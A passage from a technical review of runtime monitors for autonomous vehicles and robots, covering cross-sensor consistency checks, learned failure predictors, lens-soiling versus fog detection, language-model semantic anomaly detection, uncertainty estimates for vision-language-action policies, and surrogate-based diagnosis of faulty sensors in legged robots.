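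The method learns from examples how reliable each test is. Suppose a test compares the camera's list of objects with the lidar's. It catches a wrong list 90% of the time, and each correct list sets off a false alarm 2% of the time. If only the camera's list is wrong, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%. If the lidar's list is wrong too, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But when both lists miss the same pedestrian, the test will almost certainly pass because the lists agree. The formula assumes that each error is caught or missed independently of the other, so it is least accurate when the sensors fail in the same way.

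The guarantees also depend on how reliably the tests respond to faults. For the Apollo graph, *κ* is 5 if a test always fails when something it covers is wrong. It drops to 3 if a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong. If the only guarantee is that a test passes when everything it covers is right, *κ* is zero.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor flagged the camera 7.2 seconds before the collision. At about 30 km/h, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repeats with different light and weather, the warning came 7.5 seconds ahead on average, with no false alarms. The monitor only raises an alarm, so another part of the car would have to apply the brakes.

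The alarm also stopped for a few metres in the original run. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their lists agreed and the tests passed.

Even when this monitor works, it shows only that an obstacle is missing from the camera's list. The only failure the graph listed for the camera program itself was an unfamiliar image, so mud on the lens would have led to the same diagnosis, although it needs a different remedy. Designers can add other causes to the graph, but they also need tests that respond differently to each cause.

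### Learning from a better sensor

A monitor can also learn which images tend to cause errors. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained such a monitor for a small drone that flew through a forest using a single forward camera. The drone's software estimated distances from the images and sorted 78 possible flight paths into safe and unsafe. On training flights, a stereo camera provided more reliable distances, so the researchers could score each image by the share of paths the software sorted correctly. A separate network learned to predict failures from the raw images and the motion between them.

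Once trained, this network needed neither the stereo camera nor the output of the software it was assessing. When its failure score rose above 0.5, the drone moved without rotating for up to three seconds, because rotation and poor exposure were known to spoil its distance estimates. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in.

The network predicted errors better than the software's own uncertainty estimate did. It gave high scores to overexposed images and fast rotations, and also to open ground, which was missing from its training data. A high score can therefore reflect either a degraded viewing condition, such as overexposure, or a gap in training. The score is useful for deciding whether to trust an image, but much less useful for identifying the cause of a problem.

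Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, developed the idea into a general method that predicts how large the errors will be in different parts of an image. The software learns to do this by comparing its estimates with those from a better sensor or with its own later estimates. For example, after a robot has seen the corner of a building from several positions, its estimate of the corner's location will usually be better than its first one. The difference between the two estimates serves as a training example, so nobody has to label the image.

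They applied the method to visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which tracks a robot's position by matching points between images while it builds a map. In tests on real-robot data, taken from more than 7 km of driving around a campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres. The network learned by itself to treat points on reflections, pedestrians and the robot's shadow as unreliable. On KITTI, a standard set of road recordings with few difficult scenes, the average position error was 0.77% with or without the method.

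Discarding doubtful points can also do harm. On two simulated drives with fast turns, the new method lost track more often than the original software. It had rejected unreliable points on the asphalt and couldn't find enough others to replace them.

The learned features gave some clues about what caused the errors. When Rabiee and Biswas used them to group image patches where the network predicted distance errors, one group contained reflections and glare, and another contained dark strips at the foot of walls. A person still had to look at each group to work out what its patches had in common.

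An older approach is to train several copies of the perception network and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. Rabiee and Biswas compared this with their method using the F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor. With three copies, the older approach scored 0.72 both in familiar surroundings and in a new neighbourhood, while theirs scored 0.69 and 0.65. Their method was better at predicting the probability of errors and needs less computation. But it can fail on unfamiliar images, like any other network, and engineers have to retrain it when they change the perception software. It also cannot learn about errors that the camera shares with the sensor used to train it. If both miss a glass door, the training data will show no mistake.

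More recent monitors often read the perception network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that activations can predict failures, but so can much simpler information. Other researchers have used the vehicle's state and the number of objects it detects to predict when a self-driving system will disengage. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a monitor has found signs of faulty perception. It may have learned to associate busy junctions with failures, in which case it could still miss a smeared lens on an empty road.

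### Dirt on the lens or fog in the air?

Some detectors check directly for a degraded view. Engineers call dirt on a sensor's outer surface soiling. Possenti and colleagues describe how mud and insects create blind spots and weaken the signal. Fog also weakens the signal by scattering light in the air, which reduces contrast and range.

A clump of mud is fairly easy to tell from fog because it covers a fixed part of the image while the scene moves behind it. A thin film of dirt or condensation is harder to tell apart, since it can make the whole image pale. For example, *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset that adds four kinds of artificial damage to driving images, includes a set of soiling patterns that imitates the look of fog.

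A perception system can tell fog from a film on the lens by how contrast changes with distance. In uniform fog, an object's contrast falls to a fraction e^(−*βd*) of its clear-weather value, where *d* is the distance and *β* measures how thick the fog is. With *β* = 0.03 per metre, 74% of the contrast remains at 10 metres and only 5% at 100 metres. A thin, even film on the lens might halve the contrast at both distances. Software that gets distances from a map or another sensor can check which pattern fits. Comparing neighbouring cameras also helps, though spray from a lorry can cover several at once.

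The same reasoning applies to lidar. Dirt on its window tends to weaken or block echoes in the same directions in every scan. Fog produces weak echoes from droplets at changing positions and shortens the sensor's range in all directions.

Most soiling detectors are networks trained on labelled images, which are scarce. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) calls this scarcity the common obstacle for research on dirty lenses and bad weather. It credits the car-parts supplier Valeo with leading work on detection and publishing the first soiling dataset, WoodScape. Artificial dirt partly makes up for the shortage. The software for *Occluded nuScenes* divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid, places random patches in the cells, and makes the patches stronger where the background is bright.

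Artificial dirt patches let researchers test the same scene with light, moderate and heavy dirt. But a high score on these patches is weak evidence that a detector will find real mud, and a score for finding dirt doesn't measure how well the detector distinguishes dirt from fog. The timing of the warning also matters. According to NHTSA, Tesla's degradation detector either missed the poor view or gave its warning just before the crash. A useful test would therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately for dirt and fog, along with how much time the warning left to respond.

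### Correct labels in a strange scene

A car sometimes does the wrong thing even when its sensors work, the view is clear and every label is right. Teslas have reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call these cases, where familiar objects appear in an unusual combination, semantic anomalies. They are real anomalies because the camera records the scene correctly.

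Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise such scenes in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a short description, such as a traffic light on a truck. The language model then reasoned step by step about whether anything in the description might confuse the car. The researchers compared this method with two conventional monitors, one that measured the object detector's uncertainty and one that measured how far an image was from normal ones. False-alarm rates are in brackets.

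| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | Object-detector errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% (22%) | 9% (42%) |
| Detector uncertainty | 30% (7%) | 80% (46%) |
| Distance from normal images | 48% (21%) | 39% (55%) |

The language model was good at recognising strange scenes but useless at finding perception errors, while the uncertainty monitor had the opposite strengths. A car that ran both could use their alarms to help identify the cause of a problem. An alarm from the language model alone would suggest a strange scene, and one from the uncertainty monitor alone would suggest faulty perception. This evidence would be imperfect, because each monitor also catches some of the other's cases. For example, the uncertainty monitor flagged 63% of the traffic lights on trucks, partly because the detector often failed to recognise the truck.

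The 92% figure is also generous, because one alarm at any moment while an anomaly was in view counted as a success. The researchers counted false alarms at every check, though, and at two checks a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average. Many came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. A car that relied on this description would ignore the sign, a false rejection caused by faulty perception. When the researchers supplied perfect descriptions instead, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

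They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm that had to put blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the objects that looked confusingly like a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. But the arm failed in about 30% of trials even with no extra object on the table, often for no visible reason. A monitor that judges whether a scene would confuse a person can't predict such failures.

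The language model in those tests, text-davinci-003, is now outdated, and newer monitors work on images directly. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, compare parts of an image with a database of normal scenes. In simulation, their best version did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o and also located the anomaly in the image. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) found that simply asking a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, is unreliable. Its method is to label images using structured reasoning, have people check the labels, and train a small model on them.

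Speed also limits what a monitor can do. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, compressed a vision-language model so that each check takes about half a second, around 50 times faster than before. A car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in that time, so such a monitor can warn of a strange scene ahead but can't replace emergency braking. The compression method also matters, since a different one reduced recall to 10.6%.

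An unusual scene isn't always a reason to raise an alarm, because the car may be handling it well. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the car's behaviour. A vision-language model processes the start of a video clip and predicts what the car should do, and the monitor compares this prediction with what the car then did. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the whole video in one step, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%. Because the comparison depends on the car's actual movement, the monitor may detect a wrong reaction too late to prevent it.

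### When the monitor has the same blind spot

All these monitors can fail along with the system they check. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports tests of several perception models on a real car. At 25 mph (40 km/h), every model missed the target object, so a monitor that compared the models would have found perfect agreement. At 10 mph, confidence in the object suddenly dropped as the car approached it. A monitor that tracked confidence over time could have caught that drop, because a nearer object should normally be easier to recognise.

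A monitor is much less useful when it fails for the same reasons as the perception system it checks. Suppose a perception system misses one hazard in 1,000, and its monitor overlooks 10% of those misses when the two fail independently. One hazard in 10,000 then gets past both. If half of the misses come from glare that also blinds the monitor, the monitor overlooks all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% in total, and about one hazard in 1,800 gets past both.

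Giving the monitor a different network from the perception system's helps if the perception system misread a clear image. If glare has erased a pedestrian from the image, the monitor needs another source of information, such as radar, and the pedestrian has to be within that sensor's view. In the Apollo test, the alarm was on while the deer was in the radar's view and stopped when the deer left it.

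## Can a learned policy tell which input it is unsure about?

The monitor in the Apollo test compared lists of obstacles from different modules. A VLA model outputs only movements, so there are no such lists to compare. Engineers often estimate the model's uncertainty to judge whether to trust those movements, and some now estimate it separately for each input.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that remains however much data engineers collect. Suppose people taught a robot arm to reach past a bottle, and half of them went 10 cm to the left of it and half 10 cm to the right. Another thousand demonstrations wouldn't help the arm's policy predict which side the next person will choose, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose the arm has to reach past a cactus,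 which was in none of the demonstrations. A few new demonstrations would show the way past it, so this uncertainty is epistemic.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the split as a sum of two variances:

Var(*a* | *x*, *D*) = E_θ[Var(*a* | *x*, *θ*)] + Var_θ[E(*a* | *x*, *θ*)]

Here *a* is the action, *x* the input and *D* the training data. The weights *θ* range over all the versions of the policy that are plausible given those data. The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread of actions within each version, averaged over the versions. The second, the epistemic part, is the spread between the average actions of different versions. At the bottle, every version goes 10 cm left half the time and 10 cm right half the time, so the first term is 100 cm² and the second is zero. At the cactus, half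 of the versions might always go 10 cm left and the others always 10 cm right. The total is still 100 cm², but it is now all in the second term.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can each come from a faulty sensor or from something unusual in the world, so the type of uncertainty alone does not identify the cause.

| | Problem in the sensor or its view | Problem in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A cracked lens, if no training image had one | An unfamiliar animal on the road |
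| Aleatoric | Grain in dim images, if training included many | A pedestrian at the kerb who may or may not cross |

The row an input belongs in depends on the training data. If engineers added thousands of cracked-lens images to that data, a cracked lens would no longer cause much epistemic uncertainty, even though it would still be faulty.

Researchers have used estimates of epistemic uncertainty to detect both faulty perception and real anomalies. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) describes several networks trained to correct a gyroscope's readings. The networks disagreed more as perturbations moved the inputs away from normal conditions, and the paper suggests using this disagreement to detect faults. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues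 (2024) use epistemic uncertainty to recognise an unfamiliar but clearly visible object, which a person could identify. If the object is hidden, the uncertainty should be aleatoric, and the remedy is to take a new picture. This rule makes sense for a hidden object but would fail for a cracked lens, because the crack would raise epistemic uncertainty and the robot would show a person a bad picture.

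### How well do the estimates separate them?

Choosing a remedy this way also requires each estimate to respond only to its own kind of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found little sign of this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a standard formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99, so photographs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

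De Jong and colleagues point out that a correlation alone doesn't prove failure, because ambiguous photographs may also be unusual ones, so they changed one cause of uncertainty at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling labels should raise only the aleatoric one. No method passed every test. An ensemble, several networks trained separately for the same job, did best on ImageNet when its members started from scratch. Its epistemic estimate barely reacted to shuffled labels (a correlation of 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate, which should not have changed with the size of the training set, followed it closely (0.947). In another ensemble, whose members all started from the same pretrained weights, each estimate followed the wrong cause with a correlation of at least 0.9. This is worrying for robots, because VLA models usually start from pretrained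 weights too.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. Under one common definition, the true epistemic and aleatoric values were also correlated with each other, at 0.42 on average. By that definition, the methods mixed up the two kinds less than earlier work had suggested. However, the datasets were tables of numbers, and images may be harder.

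Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, compared 19 combinations of methods for outlining tumours and other structures in medical images. Wherever a method had a separate epistemic component, that component averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. Multiplying it by a constant didn't help. Ensembles were best at separating the two, probably because their members differ more than copies derived from a single training run.

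Christensen and colleagues tested the epistemic estimates partly by how well the estimates detected blurred and noisy images, which the researchers counted as unfamiliar inputs. Even detecting damaged images is hard. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this with photographs of faces and measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen damaged image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The epistemic estimate reached 0.599 and the aleatoric one 0.587. For partly covered faces, the epistemic estimate did worse than a single network's ordinary confidence.

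### Ensembles, altered weights and distance

Nobody can average over every plausible version of a policy, so engineers approximate the epistemic term, for example by measuring how much the outputs of an ensemble's members differ.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, worked out how to do this for a common type of VLA model. Such a model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a sequence of movements. At each step, the network supplies a velocity, the direction and size of the adjustment. The disagreement between two policies with velocities *v*₁ and *v*₂ is

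*D* = ∫₀¹ *s*/(1 − *s*) · E‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖² d*s*

where *s* runs from 0 at the random start to 1 at the finished movement. The factor *s*/(1 − *s*) gives most weight to disagreements near the end. Römer and colleagues proved that for ideal velocities this integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

They tested the score on a real robot arm, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. Two policies gave a balanced accuracy of 73%, which is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Using four policies raised it to 78% but increased the extra computing time per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds.

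A cheaper option is to make a second version by slightly altering the weights of the first. In Römer and colleagues' test, this lowered balanced accuracy to 68%. Lee and Har built a whole method on it. They add to selected weight matrices a random change

Δ*W* = (*σ*/√*d*) *AB*ᵀ

where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers, *d* is the number of inputs to the layer and *σ* sets the strength. The original policy and four altered copies then start from the same random numbers, and the variance of their predicted actions is the uncertainty score. Only the original moves the robot. Where the training data tie down what to do, a small change to the weights should hardly affect the action.

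In 6,000 simulated runs with changed objects, positions or surroundings, the score separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.866. Varying the random start of one unaltered policy, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, gave 0.814. On a real arm trained with a green cup and tested with a black one, the method's AUROC was 0.862. The method needs no further training, but its strength must be tuned. In a smaller test on the real arm, the AUROC was 0.750 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.400, worse than guessing, at 0.3. Lee and Har chose the strength using 30 runs, including 10 failures, so tuning still required collecting failed runs.

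The remaining approach measures how far an input lies from the training data, instead of measuring disagreement. Distances between raw images mean little, since a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. Engineers therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. This fails if the network gives unrelated inputs nearly the same embedding, a problem known as feature collapse. Wizgall and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates from a method that constrains its network to preserve distances correlated at 0.65 with true epistemic uncertainty, against 0.38 for a related method without the constraint. The two methods also differed in other ways.

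Distance from the training data can also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on measurements of white wines and then showed them red ones. Distance alone identified the reds with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers selected red and white wines equally far from the training data, the two methods that had tracked epistemic uncertainty best fell to about 0.54. An ensemble did best, at 0.67.

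### A variance for each input

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, used distance to build separate uncertainty estimates for the inputs of SmolVLA, a small VLA model that controlled a simulated arm in ten household tasks. SmolVLA receives images from two cameras, one overlooking the workspace and one on the wrist, along with the instruction and the arm's state, including its position. Keller and colleagues froze the trained policy and attached small programs called heads, each of which reads one set of embeddings.

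A head compares the current embedding *z* with the embeddings *Z* of observations from the training demonstrations:

*k*(*z*, *z*′) = exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖² / 2*ℓ*²)

*u*(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*, *Z*) (*K* + *λI*)⁻¹ *k*(*Z*, *z*)

The function *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth *ℓ*. The matrix *K* holds the similarities among the training observations, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small constant, 0.001 for the heads on single inputs. The uncertainty *u* therefore starts at 1, and the formula subtracts the part that the training observations cover. The result is the variance of a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

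With a single training observation at distance *d*, the formula shrinks to

*u* = 1 − exp(−*d*²/*ℓ*²)/(1 + *λ*)

At the training observation, *u* is about 0.001. It rises to 0.63 one bandwidth away and 0.98 two bandwidths away. Adding an exact copy of that observation would barely change the 0.63, because the matrix *K* accounts for the overlap. Adding a different observation one bandwidth away on the opposite side would lower it to 0.35. So making a new scene look familiar takes varied demonstrations around it rather than repeats of the same one.

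Fitting a head requires no further training and no record of the robot's successes or failures. It takes one pass of the training observations through the policy and one matrix factorisation. A head that uses all the inputs together took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor to score 500 starting scenes, while Römer and colleagues' two-policy score took 38.8 minutes.

On the standard version of the ten tasks, this head ranked the tasks by difficulty about as well as the two policies did, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 between uncertainty and failure. But counting the demonstrations of each task gave a correlation of 0.82. The standard benchmark mostly tests whether a score separates practised tasks from unpractised ones. Scenes within a task differ little, and after some practice, 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated runs of the same scene. Keller and colleagues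 changed the inputs to make the test harder.

### Which head responded to which change

They attached a raw head to each of the four inputs, upstream of where the network mixes them. The table shows each raw head's AUROC for distinguishing changed starting observations from unchanged ones. The left column groups the changes by cause.

| Cause | Change | Workspace camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Arm state |
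|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Wrist image black | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor fault | Workspace camera shifted 4 cm and turned 6° | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor fault | Reported arm position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Sensor fault | Noise on both images | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Degraded view | Light at 40% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in the world | Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
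| Change in the world | Another object beside the target | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change of instruction | Translated into German | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mismatch | Instruction for objects that are absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The heads located the changed input well. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is guaranteed, since a raw head whose input stays the same receives the same numbers as before. The useful result is that the affected heads usually responded. Separate heads can also detect changes that a combined score dilutes. The state head clearly detected the 3 cm error in the reported arm position, but the head that read all the inputs together did not detect it at all, scoring 0.50.

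In the last row, a robot might be told to pick up a mug when there is none on the table. The instruction and the table are both familiar, so no raw head reacted. Keller and colleagues also attached four fused heads, which read the same inputs after the network has mixed them. The fused instruction head detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.81, and the fused state head with 0.99. Because the inputs are mixed, a fused head doesn't show which one caused the problem. When the wrist image went black, the fused instruction head also reacted strongly, at 0.94, although the instruction hadn't changed. The two types of head work best together, because an alarm from the fused heads alone suggests an unfamiliar combination of familiar inputs.

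Once the arm is moving, a change in one input can affect the others. When the researchers switched to another task's instruction mid-run, the arm moved differently, which changed what the cameras recorded. The raw state head then scored 0.68 and the raw wrist camera head 0.63, while the raw instruction head stayed at 0.50 because the new instruction was familiar. An engineer relying only on the raw scores would have suspected the state and wrist camera inputs, which were fine.

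### Is it the camera or the scene?

An alarm from a camera head shows that the camera's images are unlike those in training, but not why. The formula's only information about the present moment is the embedding *z*, which the policy computes from the image. In the measurement equation, a change in the scene *x*, the viewing conditions *e* or the fault *f* can each move the image away from the training data, and the head measures only how far. In the table, image noise and a displaced target object raised the two camera heads' values in a similar pattern (0.67 and 0.82 for the noise, 0.67 and 0.92 for the object).

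A faulty camera can also produce familiar images. When Keller and colleagues froze the wrist image for 60 steps during a run, the raw wrist head scored 0.48, no better than guessing, because the frozen frame looked like any other wrist image. A head near the policy's output reached 0.67, perhaps because the old image no longer matched the rest of the input.

Comparing the two cameras provides some of the missing evidence. Moving the workspace camera raised the output of only its own head, while moving an object raised the output of both heads. But hiding three quarters of the target in the workspace image also raised only that camera's output, to 0.69. In a real kitchen, the obstruction could be a smear on the lens or a cereal box in front of it.

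Even a fairly reliable alarm pattern may not show whether a camera has failed or the scene has changed. Suppose scene changes are ten times as common as camera faults, and exactly one camera head raises an alarm in 90% of faults and 20% of scene changes. When only one head raises an alarm, the odds are 10 × 0.2 to 0.9, or about 2 to 1, that the scene has changed.

The robot therefore needs evidence that differs depending on the cause. Frame counters and timestamps can expose some frozen cameras, and a light meter can show that the room is dark. A depth sensor could confirm that a new object stands beside the target. Designers could also collect images with known defects and fit a second head to them. A low score on that head and a high one on the original would mean that the image resembles a known defect more than any normal scene, though a defect missing from the collection would still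 look like something new. Other researchers go beyond measuring novelty and estimate how much a policy would benefit from removing a suspected image defect.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Keller and colleagues stress that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to failure. When they altered the starting observations, changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Mild image noise raised the wrist head's score without any observed loss of success. Among the changes that a head near the policy's output detected almost perfectly, some reduced success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Scene changes that this head detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points. A low score doesn't prove that the policy is competent, since it may have trained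 on a scene without learning to handle it.

Römer and colleagues found the same problem with detectors that look only for new inputs. Two such detectors raised no alarm on 58% and 54% of the successful runs, compared with 81% for a detector that measures disagreement between policies. But in Lee and Har's test with the black cup, a novelty detector scored 0.948 and beat their own method. They suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely related when a robot has only one task. In their simulations, the same detector's score ranged from 0.542 to 0.968.

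An alarm's usefulness also depends on what happens after it. Keller and colleagues tested this by handing the most uncertain cases to a second policy, which stood in for human help and had trained on the same kinds of change. The second policy succeeded in 71% of runs on changed inputs, compared with 58% for the first, and both succeeded in 79% on unchanged inputs. They scored each method of choosing cases within a task on a scale where random choice gets 0 and the best choice in hindsight gets 1. The head near the policy's output scored 0.46, compared with only 0.11 on the standard scenes, and the two-policy ensemble scored 0.40.

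Most of the benefit came from a few types of change. With a black wrist image, the first policy never succeeded, while the second succeeded in half of the runs. With heavily reworded instructions, success rose from 13% to 58%. But when something partly hid the target, the second policy did 9 percentage points worse than the first, so switching to it in those cases would have lowered success even if the alarm had correctly flagged the image as unfamiliar.

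## Can a policy's failure be traced to one sensor or one image defect?

An uncertainty head can show which of a robot's inputs is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar input may be harmless. To decide what to repair, engineers need to know which input is making the robot fail. Recent methods estimate this from outside the robot's policy, without changing it, for walking robots with faulty sensors and robot arms with corrupted camera images.

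### A regular stride plus corrections

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) studies a trained policy that makes simulated four-legged robots walk. In all 16 runs, a constant error of 0.3 radians per second in one gyroscope reading kept one of them, the Go2 robot dog, from walking properly.

To trace such failures, they built a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy's outputs but never moves the robot. For each of the 12 joints *j*, it predicts the target position as

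*u*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ(*φ*, *v*) + *b*ⱼ(*φ*, *v*) + Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ

Here *φ* is the phase (how far the robot is through its stride), *v* is the commanded speed, and *g* is the regular gait. The rest is a correction, made up of a baseline *b* and a contribution *c* from each of 57 inputs. Each contribution is the input's reading, in standard deviations from its usual value, times a weight that varies over the stride.

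Ziegler and colleagues fitted the surrogate to the policy's recorded inputs and actions. They then used fault-free runs to work out the normal size and spread of every correction in each twentieth of the stride, and the normal contribution of every input.

In an invented example, the correction to one joint at some point in the stride is normally 0.02 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is now 0.08. The method flags this correction because it is six standard deviations from normal, and the threshold is two. The extra 0.06 must come from the inputs, because the gait and the baseline depend only on phase and speed. Each sensor's score is the change in its contribution. The thigh encoder, which measures the joint's angle, might contribute 0.05 more than usual, the gyroscope 0.015 more and a foot sensor 0.005 less. The method adds up each sensor's scores over all flagged joints and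 moments and selects the sensor with the highest total.

The repair changes only that sensor's input. If the reading normally rises and falls with the stride, as a joint angle does, the software replaces it with the average healthy reading for that point in the stride. If the reading normally stays almost constant, the software estimates a fixed error and subtracts it. The estimate moves 1% of the way towards the current discrepancy 50 times per second, so it reaches half of a constant error after 1.4 seconds and 92% after 5 seconds.

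### What the repairs achieved

The tests covered 37 faults, including offsets, drift, and stuck or missing readings. For 20 of them, Ziegler and colleagues also tested the repair in 640 new runs, half of which included a push. The offline version diagnosed each fault from 16 earlier runs with that fault. The online version had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within a single run.

| How the sensor to repair was chosen | Faults identified (of 37) | Runs with successful walking (of 640) |
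|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 |
| Boosted-tree surrogate | 5 | 277 |
| Structured surrogate, online | – | 382 |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 | 408 |
| Structured surrogate, offline | 27 | 429 |
| Correct sensor supplied | 37 | 451 |

Repairing the sensor with the most unusual reading was slightly worse than doing nothing, probably because one bad sensor makes the robot stagger and the healthy sensors then give unusual but correct readings. The surrogate does better because it weights each unusual reading by how far it pushes the robot's actions in the abnormal direction.

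Gradients measure how strongly the policy's output responds to each input, but computing them requires access to the policy's weights. On the Go2 robot, gradients identified more faults than the surrogate but led to fewer successful runs. On the Go1 and the ANYmal C, they identified more faults and led to more successful runs, 602 of 704 compared with 570 for the surrogate.

### Why the pushes matter

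A push is a real anomaly. If the monitor classified it as a fault, it would replace a correct gyroscope or joint reading with an average one just when the policy needed the correct reading to keep the robot upright.

In 64 fault-free runs, some with sensor noise or a 250-newton push lasting 0.2 seconds, the online monitor never triggered. The robot failed to walk properly in 29 of these runs, so the monitor wasn't just reacting to bad walking. With zero alarms in 64 runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.7%.

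The trigger rule also makes this test easier than it sounds. The monitor calculates the share of abnormal corrections in each second and triggers when the lower quartile of those shares over the run so far exceeds a threshold. About three quarters of the seconds so far must therefore be above the threshold. The push came at 6 seconds, after five complete one-second windows. If those were below the threshold, the push could set off an alarm only if nearly every later second of the 20-second run was above it.

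The same rule would make the monitor slow to detect a fault that began midway through a run. In the tests, every fault was present from the start, and 444 of the 454 triggers came at 5.48 seconds, the earliest time allowed, before the robot had been pushed. So the monitor almost never had to diagnose a fault in a robot that had just been pushed. A lasting disturbance, such as a slope or a heavy load, would be a harder test than a brief push.

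### Why equally accurate trees gave worse diagnoses

The boosted-tree surrogate, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, predicted the policy's actions on clean runs about as well as the structured surrogate (97.6% of the variation explained, versus 97.7%), but it identified only 5 of the 37 faults. Ziegler and colleagues did not establish why, but other research suggests some explanations.

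Clean data may not determine which input deserves credit for a prediction. If two sensors always agree in normal walking, a model that uses only one of them makes the same predictions as a model that averages both, until a sensor fails. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the models' rankings of input importance differed greatly, especially when one model was built from trees and the other was linear.

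The structured surrogate's contributions are the terms of its sum, but trees need a separate algorithm to calculate theirs. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of TreeSHAP whose results depend on how each tree is built. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents two trees that compute the same function but whose inputs this version ranks differently.

Trees also handle extreme readings poorly. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) explains that a standard tree returns the same constant however far an input lies outside the training data. In the structured surrogate, a reading ten standard deviations from normal contributes twice as much as one five standard deviations away, so a badly wrong sensor stands out.

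Boosted trees helped on the other two robots. With a version that predicted actions directly, successful walking runs rose from 197 to 266 of 352 on the Go1 and from 162 to 239 on the ANYmal C. The results don't rule out trees for diagnosis, but they show that engineers should test a surrogate on faults as well as on clean predictions.

### How the choice of faults affects the result

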